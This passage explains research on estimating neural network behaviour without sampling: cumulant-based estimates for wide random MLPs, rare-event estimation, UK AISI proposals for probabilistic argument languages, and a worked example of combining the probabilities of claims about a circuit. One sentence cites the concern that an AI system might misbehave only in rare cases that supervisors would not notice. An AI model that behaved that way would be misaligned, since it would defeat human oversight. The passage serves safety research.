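Researchers at the center do have a working method for a much simpler case, an MLP with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate the network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running it on any of them.

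A heuristic estimate can track the distribution of activations from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3*x* + 4*y*), where *x* and *y* are independent Gaussian inputs with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The sum 3*x* + 4*y* has a variance of 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The neuron's average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average from 100 random samples would give a standard error of about 0.29.

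In later layers, the activations are correlated and no longer exactly Gaussian. The method describes them with cumulants, which are the means, the covariances and higher-order terms that measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. Tracking more of these terms takes more computation but usually reduces the error in wide networks.

For networks of width 256, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked terms up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on smaller steps that hardly affect the count.

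The method does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which that many samples would usually miss, the typical error was less than 30%.

*Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, lists this kind of estimation as an open problem. The institute is concerned that an AI system might misbehave only in the rare cases where human supervisors would not notice.

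The biggest obstacle is training. A random network has no learned mechanism to explain, so treating its weights as noise works well. Training gives the weights structure, and Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator would need information about the training process to find that structure. Their accuracy guarantees cover only random networks and don't extend to very deep ones. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for ordinary text.

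They nevertheless conjecture that some method based on a network's mechanism, given access to the training history, can estimate the network's behaviour as well as any other method. They call this bold because it would mean one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

### Arguments whose claims carry probabilities

Most interpretability arguments are in ordinary language, which a heuristic estimator could not use directly. UK AISI's agenda includes proposals for languages between ordinary prose and formal logic. An argument would consist of numbered claims with defined terms, linked in a graph that shows which claims support which. Some claims could be formal and others in words, and a reader or a program could check each step separately. UK AISI intends these languages for the reasoning of AI systems, but the same format could express an argument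 about a circuit.

The agenda also includes the problem of keeping probabilities consistent between detailed and general descriptions of the same thing. A related proposal, Scientist AI, would assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language, so that people could get its own probability for a statement instead of a prediction of what a human would say. UK AISI presents these languages as research problems, not as working systems.

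As with Lan and colleagues' proposed platform, the combined probability depends on how the claims are related. Suppose a researcher's account of the name task needs three claims:

- The name movers copy the name they attend to (95%).
- The S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name (90%).
- No other component affects the choice between the names (80%).

If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%. If at most one of them can be false, it is 65%. If the first two can be false only when the third is false too, it is 80%. Without an argument about how the claims depend on one another, we can conclude only that the chance is between 65% and 80%.
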